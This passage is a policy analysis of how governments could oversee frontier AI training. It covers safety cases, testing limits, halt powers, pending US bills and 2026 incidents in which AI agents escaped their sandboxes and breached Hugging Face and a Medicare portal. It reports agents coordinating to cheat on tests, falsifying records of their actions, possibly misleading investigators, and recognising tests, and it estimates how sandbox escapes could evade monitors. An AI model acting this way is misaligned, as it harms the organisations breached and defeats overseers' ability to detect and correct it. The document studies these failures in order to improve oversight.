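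US export controls on encryption are a good precedent for De Mooy's position. For decades the government published the strength of encryption at which the controls applied, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Publishing a trigger for reviews of AI models would let developers know during training that a review was coming, without helping anyone cheat on the tests. If the trigger is secret, NSA officials can still have justified confidence in a model, but Congress, the states and allied governments cannot tell whether they do.

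Her proposal for the end of the review period is less convincing. If time ran out, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. This would protect companies from open-ended delay, but it would also let a model through when the testers were too busy to finish.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power.

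The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes company guidelines that cover three kinds of protection. First, training should not reward cheating, so developers should clean up tasks that a model can win dishonestly and penalise it when it tries. Second, developers should test containment by using saved copies of the model to attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model works, and fix any gaps they find. Third, monitoring should include alarms that reach a person on call and records that nobody can alter afterwards. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover internal or public deployment.

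Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The individual vetoes guard against one manager in a hurry, but all the reviewers work for the company, and the same competitive pressure could affect them all.

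In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage. It did not propose that a government should approve the safety cases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that, five days before publishing the guidelines, OpenAI had proposed international safety standards that it said were not meant to introduce licensing, compulsory pre-release review or approval of models. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's later proposal for limits on superintelligence left the role of governments open. A legislature that wanted officials to read the safety cases would have to write that duty into law.

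To check a safety case, an official would need far more than the document itself. Suppose it claims that the model will not reach the internet unnoticed during the next two weeks of training, because the sandbox stops 99% of attempts and the monitor catches 99% of the rest. If the two safeguards fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds unnoticed. But if the skill needed to escape the sandbox also helps the model evade the monitor, the figure could be as high as one in 100. Over 1,000 attempts, the lower rate gives about a one-in-ten chance of a hidden escape, while the higher rate would lead to about ten hidden escapes.

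To find out which figure is closer, the official would need the latest saved copy of the model and permission to attack the real sandbox with it. They would also need the record of what the monitor missed, the original logs, and a chance to speak to engineers who disagreed with the case. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that OpenAI has agreed to give much of this material, including saved copies, source code, training data and monitoring systems, to the outside evaluators described in *Reporting duties and outside auditors*. Since that material can be assembled for evaluators, the obstacle to giving it to officials must be something else.

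The case should also include an expiry date, because reinforcement learning changes the model and an argument that held earlier may fail after another two weeks of training. In the example run, a new case every two weeks would mean about six reviews in 90 days. If each review took officials a month, the run would end before they finished the third.

Somebody must also decide how much risk is too much. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves the reviewer to determine what is unacceptable. OpenAI gave no figure when it approved Astra. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent", though other dangerous industries have used such cases for years. A government could require safety cases now, but its reviewers would have few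 agreed standards for rejecting one.

### What testers can miss

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. Suppose a model produces a working attack once in every 1,000 attempts. Testers who try 500 times have a 61% chance of never seeing it succeed, while a criminal who tries 10,000 times will almost certainly get a working attack. Better prompts or extra tools, which the testers may not think of, might raise the success rate to one in ten. Testers can reduce this problem by making more attempts, using specialist attackers and testing versions of the model without safeguards, as CAISI does, but they cannot test every method that somebody will invent later.

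More attempts do not help if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Officials can ask for records of ordinary internal use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test, and compare its behaviour in the two settings. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set a level above which training may not continue. The guidelines also recommend that automated graders not see a model's written reasoning, because training might then reward reasoning that looks innocent, and the model could learn to hide its intentions. A government could ask for the records immediately, and the precautions are sensible, but they depend on the developer being able to tell when a model has recognised a test.

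Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the science of testing was still at an early stage, so even perfectly secure access to the right model might not show whether it was safe. Testing has improved since, but models have also become more capable. An official should therefore treat a failed test as strong evidence of danger and a passed one as fairly weak evidence of safety.

An agency also needs enough people and chips. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, planned to put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about whether models could secretly work against the company. Doing the same work year-round at five developers would take 30 specialists, not counting any needed to examine biology or hacking. Recruiting them from the developers can be awkward. CAISI's previous director, Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job after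 four days. White House officials had reportedly been worried about his ties to Anthropic.

CAISI draws on specialists from other agencies through a joint task force, which helps with subjects such as nuclear weapons. Outside evaluators could do some of the remaining work. Computing is easier to buy than expertise, but a government repeating 300 segments of the example run would need 3,000 chips for the whole 90 days. It would have to book them before it knew which runs were suspicious.

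### Inspectors as a security risk

Each additional person or machine with access to a model creates another way to steal it. The weights are files, and someone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards and out of inspectors' reach. A government's copy might be a more attractive target than the company's if it were stored with copies from four rivals. Training records are also valuable, because they could show a competitor which data and methods worked. A developer that resists inspection for these reasons may be protecting the public as well as its profits.

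The simplest protection is to leave the model where it is. Officials can work in a room at the developer's data centre, without phones or storage devices, and take out only their notes. A slow connection would also help. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting data flow in and out of groups of chips, so that the chips can still be used to answer questions in text but cannot join a large training run elsewhere. The same limit would slow a thief, because copying a two-terabyte model at 10 kilobytes a second, which is ample for text, would take more than six years. A government could use these arrangements now, although a tester working in the developer's building has to trust that the developer has connected the right model.

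Confidential computing could ensure that a chip runs only a program that the developer and the tester have both approved, while hiding the weights from the tester and the test questions from the developer. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-equipped state. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to test AI systems without exposing confidential data (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

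Shavit's trusted cluster would protect training records as well as weights, but only if both sides believed that nobody had tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart say that would be difficult between rival states. It should be easier between a company and its own government, which can vet the staff, guard the building and prosecute theft. The company would still have to trust officials not to pass what they learned to a rival or use their access to pressure it over something else. Baker and colleagues would limit that danger by restricting inspections to very large amounts of computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement carried out through the chips.

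## The power to stop a training run or a release

Suppose that in the sixth week of the example run, a government tester finds that the latest saved copy of the model can attack a power grid. The developer disagrees and keeps training. If no law lets anyone order a halt, officials can argue with the company or publish the finding, but publishing it would also tell criminals what the model can do.

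Better monitoring prevents little additional harm if officials cannot stop most of the dangerous models it finds. Suppose monitoring finds a dangerous model in time in 80% of cases, and officials stop a quarter of the models found. They then prevent the harm in 20% of cases. Perfect monitoring would raise that to only 25%, while stopping three-quarters of the models found, with no improvement in monitoring, would raise it to 60%.

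A power to halt can also make it harder for officials to find out whether a model is safe, because a developer that might lose weeks of work over a bad test result has a reason not to run the test. This matters more if officials rely on the company's reports than if they have their own access to the model.

### What a halt would stop

An order to stop training keeps a model from becoming more capable, but leaves the developer with every copy it has already saved. The order also comes when there is the least evidence to justify it, since nobody can be sure what the finished model would do. Meanwhile, the developer pays for idle hardware, which at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour would cost almost $5 million a day for 100,000 chips.

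An order against internal deployment bars a company's staff and automated agents from using a model. Officials have to know that the model exists, and they may not if the company hasn't announced it. An order against release is the easiest to enforce, because customers and journalists would notice a breach. But the company could still use the model internally, and someone could steal it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system after a serious incident, but it could miss incidents that happen before a model is released. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill covers systems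 offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It might well not have covered the breach.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026, under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. It can demand documents and information, and fine a provider that refuses or gives false answers. If the answers do not settle whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the provider to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk the evaluation revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

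A provider that ignores such a requirement risks the fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue described in *Reporting duties and outside auditors*. It has the right to answer the Commission's findings before it is fined and to challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act mostly concern what a company sells in Europe, and the act does not mention stopping a training run. The Commission might argue that only a halt would reduce a particular risk enough, but a developer training its model in Texas would surely contest that, and a developer that never offered the model in Europe would be largely beyond the Commission's reach. Using these powers also takes time, so they suit a model already on the market better than a training run with three weeks left.

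### How Washington stopped Anthropic's models

The United States has no equivalent statute, but in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. They were then the company's most advanced, and the suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In the same month, Executive Order 14409 had ruled out compulsory approval of models.

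Export controls restrict what may leave the country or reach foreign nationals. They let the government act fast, because American law exempts export-control decisions from the usual public-notice requirements and from most ordinary judicial review. The government does not have to publish its evidence or convince anyone outside government that a model is dangerous.

The episode shows that Washington can stop a frontier model, but it gives the public little assurance about how Washington will use that power. The same administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. An outsider who sees only that a model is no longer available can't easily tell whether the government is responding to a real danger or continuing a political quarrel. Export controls are also an awkward way to stop a training run by American staff on American soil.

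### The proposals before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three detailed plans for a power designed to stop a training run or a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan revised in November; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, the AEGIS Act.

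The table gives FRONTIER's rules on testing and halts as of July, when Trahan introduced the bill with Representative Jay Obernolte. The source is the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office.

| Proposal | Who tests, and when | Grounds for stopping a model | Who can stop it | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private bodies, continuously, at the largest developers | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary | Keeps stronger ones, since the November revision |
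| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations, before release | No approval for release | The new regulator | Keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal or external deployment | Failure to meet federal safety standards, or a serious and immediate danger | The Commerce Secretary | Keeps stronger ones |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators, periodically | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides some |

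MONITOR would create a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A licence shifts the burden of delay to the developer, who has to wait until the regulator is satisfied. But a company waiting for a release licence can still use the model internally.

Judging by public summaries, FRONTIER's emergency orders would have the widest reach of these halting powers, covering development, internal use and deployment. They would apply to any developer that had used more than 10²⁶ operations on a model, whatever its revenue. The continuing outside assessments are much narrower, and in the July version applied only to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Officials could therefore halt a well-funded newcomer's training run but would have fewer ways to learn that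 a halt was needed.

### Who should do the testing

FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verifiers, which can recruit faster and pay better than a government agency. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, thinks such organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. The American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency information about a model's training and safety tests, and access to the model before its first release and after substantial changes.

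According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the bill shares the weakness of De Mooy's proposal.

An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing AI models. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to supply code, training data and weights on request. Officials would learn a great deal from the programme, but deployment would depend on taking part in it, which is a much weaker requirement than passing a test.

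Representative Pramila Jayapal would go furthest in licensing the companies themselves. Her framework, which is not yet a bill, would require any AI company valued at $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress, with reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A charter could give the government enormous leverage over a company, but it is a clumsy way to stop one bad training run because few officials would close a company over a single test.

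### Limits on speed

SAFE would also let officials act before any particular model looked dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which models build their successors with essentially no human involvement.

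Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved in the same direction since the company's draft became public in October. On 30 November he outlined legislation with risk assessments before training or internal deployment, embedded evaluators and government authority to block unsafe models. It might also include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, which would give testers time to examine the model first. Amodei still considers a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

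Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would cover systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and those capable of dominating humans, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A ban avoids arguments about how much risk is acceptable, but someone would still have to decide when a model in training had met the ban's definition, and that measurement would be disputed because models already exceed most people at some tasks and fail at others.

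### Whether a judge should decide first

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal body could suspend a model.

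This design is sensible because a judge has no stake in the government's quarrels with a company and can demand to see the evidence. The narrow list of dangers would keep officials from using a safety law against a model because they disliked its answers on politics. Anthropic has had a particular reason to want such protection since June, though other developers and their customers would benefit too. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

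The July version of FRONTIER uses almost the same figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion, so they are not the main difference between the two proposals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note, observes that no incident disclosed by a leading lab has done that much harm. Both proposals concern the risk of such harm, so officials could act before it happened, but they would have to show that it was imminent, and neither figure specifies how likely it must be. In the worked example, the developer runs a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, a risk that a judge could reasonably find intolerable but not imminent.

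This is a serious weakness during training, because the best time to stop a model could be when its danger is least imminent. The model may be months from release and locked in a data centre where no criminal can reach it.

FRONTIER lets the Commerce Secretary issue an order before having to defend it. In the July version, a provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

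The value of letting officials act before a court rules depends on how often they would be right. Suppose a court takes a week to decide, and a model as dangerous as officials believe has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm in that week. If officials are right, stopping it immediately saves an expected $1 billion. If a month's pause while rivals continue costs the developer $1 billion, a week's pause costs about $230 million, whether or not officials are right. Acting before the court rules is therefore better on average if officials are right in more than about 23% of cases. If the potential harm were $10 billion, the expected saving would be only $100 million, so it would be better to wait for the court even if officials were always right.

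The calculation assumes that officials are trying to prevent harm. If they might use the power to punish a company or favour its rival, the case for asking a judge first is stronger. Emergency hearings, which courts can hold within days, would shorten the delay. FRONTIER's safeguards address part of this concern, and the July bill would also make its procedure the only way for a federal body to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. An administration could still try to justify a halt on other grounds, such as export controls.

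Penalties matter too, because a company may find it cheaper to disobey. The July version of FRONTIER would fine a company up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order. A single violation would cost at most $300 million over 30 days, less than a third of the cost of the month's pause in the example. The Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day would total $600 million, still less than the cost of the pause. FRONTIER also makes wilful violations criminal, and the prospect of prison would probably influence an executive more than either fine.

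### Eighteen months without most of the rules

The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is long enough for six consecutive 90-day training runs.

The government would need some of that time to write safety standards, recruit evaluators and arrange secure access at several companies. In the earlier staffing example, examining just one kind of risk at five developers took 30 specialists. Hurried standards could let dangerous models through and give officials unfounded confidence. Beyer says Congress must act swiftly and "get it right". He and his co-sponsors are still asking experts for comments on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

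Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills and the delay its biggest problem. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin says he thinks AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of developing their successors as soon as the summer of 2027, and that any limits on this need to be in place within three to nine months. His forecast may well be wrong, but if it is even roughly right, a law that took full effect in the second half of 2028 would come too late to control the change it was written for. He has more hope for California, where Governor Newsom's recommendations include a cap on the computing that companies may devote to AI-run research.

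During the wait, the Secretary could halt a model but would have few new ways to find out that it was dangerous. Officials would depend on voluntary testing, state reporting laws and whatever companies told them. Congress could shorten the gap by requiring access to models and incident reports immediately, and leaving only the safety standards for later. The July version of FRONTIER would give its regulator 180 days to write the main rules, though the government would have less to do because private bodies would do the assessments.

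### Who pays, and what states may add

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model told to make money hacked into bank accounts, for example, the developer could no longer escape liability simply by calling the behaviour unforeseeable. A criminal who deliberately used a model to build a worm would present a different problem, because the user would have intended the attack. Nor would the clause enable a developer to pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceeded its assets.

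The July version of FRONTIER preserved generally applicable laws, which would have let people bring ordinary negligence claims, but it would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Trahan's November revision instead sets a federal minimum and lets stricter state laws stand. Jacobs likewise describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling". Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including California's. The company wrote in June that states should keep full authority in the absence of a strong federal law, so the dispute is partly about whether its draft is strong enough to justify overriding state laws. A single national rule would be simpler for developers, but states could no longer fill gaps in it as quickly.

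None of these proposals was law in early December. Any bill that the present Congress does not pass will lapse in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump, who can veto any bill, has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even united Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

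## Who found out, and when, in the AI incidents of 2026

Officials who have the power to halt a test or training run can't use it unless they know something has gone wrong. In 2026, AI agents run by several developers broke into other organisations' computers during tests or training, and some of these breaches went unnoticed for weeks or months. These incidents provide a rough test of liability, safety frameworks and direct monitoring.

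The table lists four of the disclosures. Dates for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, are in Australian time. A dash marks a missing date or detail.

| Event | Who noticed first | Developer knew | Victim knew | Government knew | Public knew | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 16 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Theft of credentials, private data and four private code repositories |
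| OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare data portal, 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | 11 September, from an email of 10 September | As for the victim, a government agency; Prime Minister's office nine days after the email | By early October | Access to internal files; no sign of access to patient records |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Anthropic, in a later review | By 30 July | — | — | 30 July | Access to three organisations' systems; a malicious software package ran on 15 systems |
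| Breaches during a Google test, May | — | By September | — | — | September | — |

The Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to investigate, which is how it found its three cases, according to Fortune (2026). The details of the harm come from the Anadolu Agency's report on Anthropic's 30 July statement. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* mentions that Meta disclosed a similar breakout that summer.

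The public knows about these cases mainly because companies chose to disclose them. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures, and that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had none. By then, Google's May test had already taken place. A handful of cases selected this way can't show how often such breaches happen. None of them was catastrophic. Victims would probably notice a catastrophe sooner, but too late to prevent it.

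### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face detected the July attack with its own monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company had closed the attacker's way in and reported the attack to law enforcement. The company did not know whose model was responsible. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later reconstruction that covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

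According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's systems led its staff to a store of stolen Hugging Face credentials. When they reported these to Hugging Face on 20 July, they learned that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the attack, and so discovered that OpenAI had probably been the attacker.

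Once OpenAI knew of the incident, it disclosed it promptly, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. Its later investigation found more harm than early accounts had described. CSIS had reported that the models accessed no customer data, but according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent downloaded a private file from a user's account.

### Warnings that reached OpenAI's staff

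OpenAI had received several warnings by then. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal service meant only to supply software. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test of hacking skills. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

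The service failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline and cancelled the agents' access. They made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, incident-response leaders did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face.

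Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. Some OpenAI staff saw agents break out more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the company did not connect its models to the attack until nine days after it began. The date on which OpenAI "knew" therefore depends on whether it means when some staff saw the warnings or when the company made the connection. An official who asked senior managers on 7 July whether their tests were under control might have received an honest but mistaken yes.

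### Eighty-three days to Canberra

The Medicare breach took much longer to come to light. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

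Apparently nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach for up to 54 days. The company's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the country's cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

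OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions about the delay at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, which Sam Altman did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting those affected. He now thought it better to warn people with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

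A government could easily remove the last nine days of delay by giving developers a staffed telephone line. OpenAI chose the 29-day delay before that. The first 54 days are the hardest to shorten, because the victim had noticed nothing and the developer did not yet know there was anything to report.

### Claims and inquiries

Liability played little visible part in revealing these incidents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, demanded records and computing without suing, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

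Hugging Face would have a plausible claim against OpenAI. Legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect negligence to be the central question in most such cases, and say that each new incident makes it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable. Hugging Face could cite the decision of 27 June to let the test continue, which OpenAI described in its own technical report. It could also rely on laws against unauthorised access to computers, though OpenAI would presumably answer that nobody there intended the access.

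The damages would probably be small. If Hugging Face could prove $10 million in losses from rebuilding systems and hiring investigators, that would equal less than 20 days of OpenAI's spending on searching its records for similar incidents, which by October exceeded $500,000 a day. The prospect of damages on that scale can't explain much of what OpenAI did. The reaction of customers, governments and its own staff probably mattered more, although outsiders can't easily see how much a company fears much larger future claims.

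Services Australia had not noticed the breach, so it could not have sued. Even once it knew, much of its loss would be the cost of checking and repairing its systems, so only punitive damages could make a claim large.

Official inquiries produced information. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to headlines collected in PULSE's *Attacked by A.I. Agents, This Start-Up Embarked on a Crusade* (2026). The Australian government set up a task force and began to consider whether the Medicare breach had broken Australian law. At a senator's request, a minister released the emails on 23 November, more than five months after the breach. They give a detailed account of the government's own delays, which a lawsuit against OpenAI might not have examined.

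### Safety policies and voluntary reports

One of the tests that OpenAI's safety framework depends on led to the Hugging Face breach. The company had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, which is a sensible way to test but makes containment more important. It had monitored its models' written reasoning for some time, but mainly during internal coding work rather than research tests. It also had a plan for responding to safety incidents, and has since begun adding to it a procedure for models that exceed their instructions.

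Voluntary reporting worked better after the breach than the framework had before it. Although SB 53 did not require a report, OpenAI disclosed its role within a day, published a long technical report on 26 August, let in outside investigators and paused some of its training. It then found the Medicare breach while reviewing old records, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Some of those organisations might never have found out without that review.

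The discoveries and the delays both depended on OpenAI, which chose when to start the review, which records to search and when to write to Canberra. A government relying on the company's published safety policy would have learned nothing from it about the Medicare breach during the summer.

### What a monitor could have seen

If the training run for OpenAI's unreleased model had been large enough to fall under a reporting rule, officials might have learned of the model from a compute report before 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes the model behind most of the attack as about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. A compute report would not have covered the attack itself or the messages between the model's agents. Even a good power meter would probably have classified the test as ordinary use of an AI model. A single agent carried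 out the Medicare breach, which would not have stood out in any count of chips or operations.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the agents' logs. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in the period studied, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The main exchange began on 8 July. Within hours, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages, many of them about ways to cheat on the test. Anyone reading those messages that evening would have had more than two days to stop the test before agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

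Delangue told Fortune (2026) that he did not understand why leading developers were not already analysing their agents' logs, which he called "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI now monitors far more of these logs. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the attack and gives no false-alarm rate. Earlier alerts had also reached its staff, who let testing continue.

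For this reason, a government evaluator inside the company might have helped most by taking the alerts more seriously. On 27 June the staff on call were deciding whether to interrupt their own company's test. An outsider with no stake in finishing it might have asked for a pause, or told senior managers what the agents were doing. No government monitor was there, so nobody knows whether one would have seen the danger or persuaded OpenAI to stop.

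The METR investigation gives some idea of how hard the work would be. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, where they spoke with nine researchers in some depth and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that AI agents had to do much of the reading, using about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The agents made mistakes, and some went unnoticed for a while. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

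In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. The examples investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a monitor who relied on logs would need copies that the agents could not alter.

The investigators depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI limited their inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier incidents in training, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They write that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their findings, and OpenAI gave them more records when they asked. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, which could take weeks or months. An official with a legal right to the same records could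 ask about events in May without an invitation from the company.

OpenAI's search covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses around 7,000 chips. At $500,000 a day, running it would cost a government more than $180 million a year, well above the $100 million for the agency imagined in *Harms too large for a developer to pay*. The government could save most of that by requiring the developer to run the search and having its own staff check the alarms and a random sample of the rest.

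### Breaches before release

All four entries in the table appear to concern testing or training, so a review before release would have come too late for them. Such a review might never have covered the model used by about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not intend to release it.

The released products may also have been safer than the models in the tests. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models were less than a hundredth as likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software it gives customers. If that holds up, a safety report on the finished product would have described a less dangerous system than the one OpenAI's staff were running in June and July. Rules that apply only once a model is released would miss the period when safeguards are weakest.

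The 2026 breaches don't show that most harm happens before release. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own tests and training runs, and a search limited to those could not find anything a customer's agent had done. The deaths and shootings behind the lawsuits described earlier all involved products already in use. The breaches are a good reason to extend monitoring and reporting to earlier stages without neglecting later ones.

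### How much sooner a duty to report would work

Australia is considering compulsory reporting of cyber incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a requirement. If the law had required a report within one day of discovery, and OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August, the Australian government would have heard by 13 August, 55 days after the breach instead of 83. Most of the delay would have remained even if OpenAI had fully complied.

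Anthropic had the same problem. Its earliest breach was in April, and if it learned of that breach only after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, it had gone at least 11 weeks without knowing. A duty to report would have had no effect during that time unless the law also required developers to search their logs.

A duty to report could have warned officials before the Hugging Face breach, if it had covered containment failures in which nobody was hurt. OpenAI's responders found the intruder in their own system on 5 July. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have expired on 8 July, three days before the attack began, but California's 15-day deadline would not have expired until 20 July. Even with a warning, officials would have had to recognise the danger quickly and persuade OpenAI to stop, since California had no power to order a halt.

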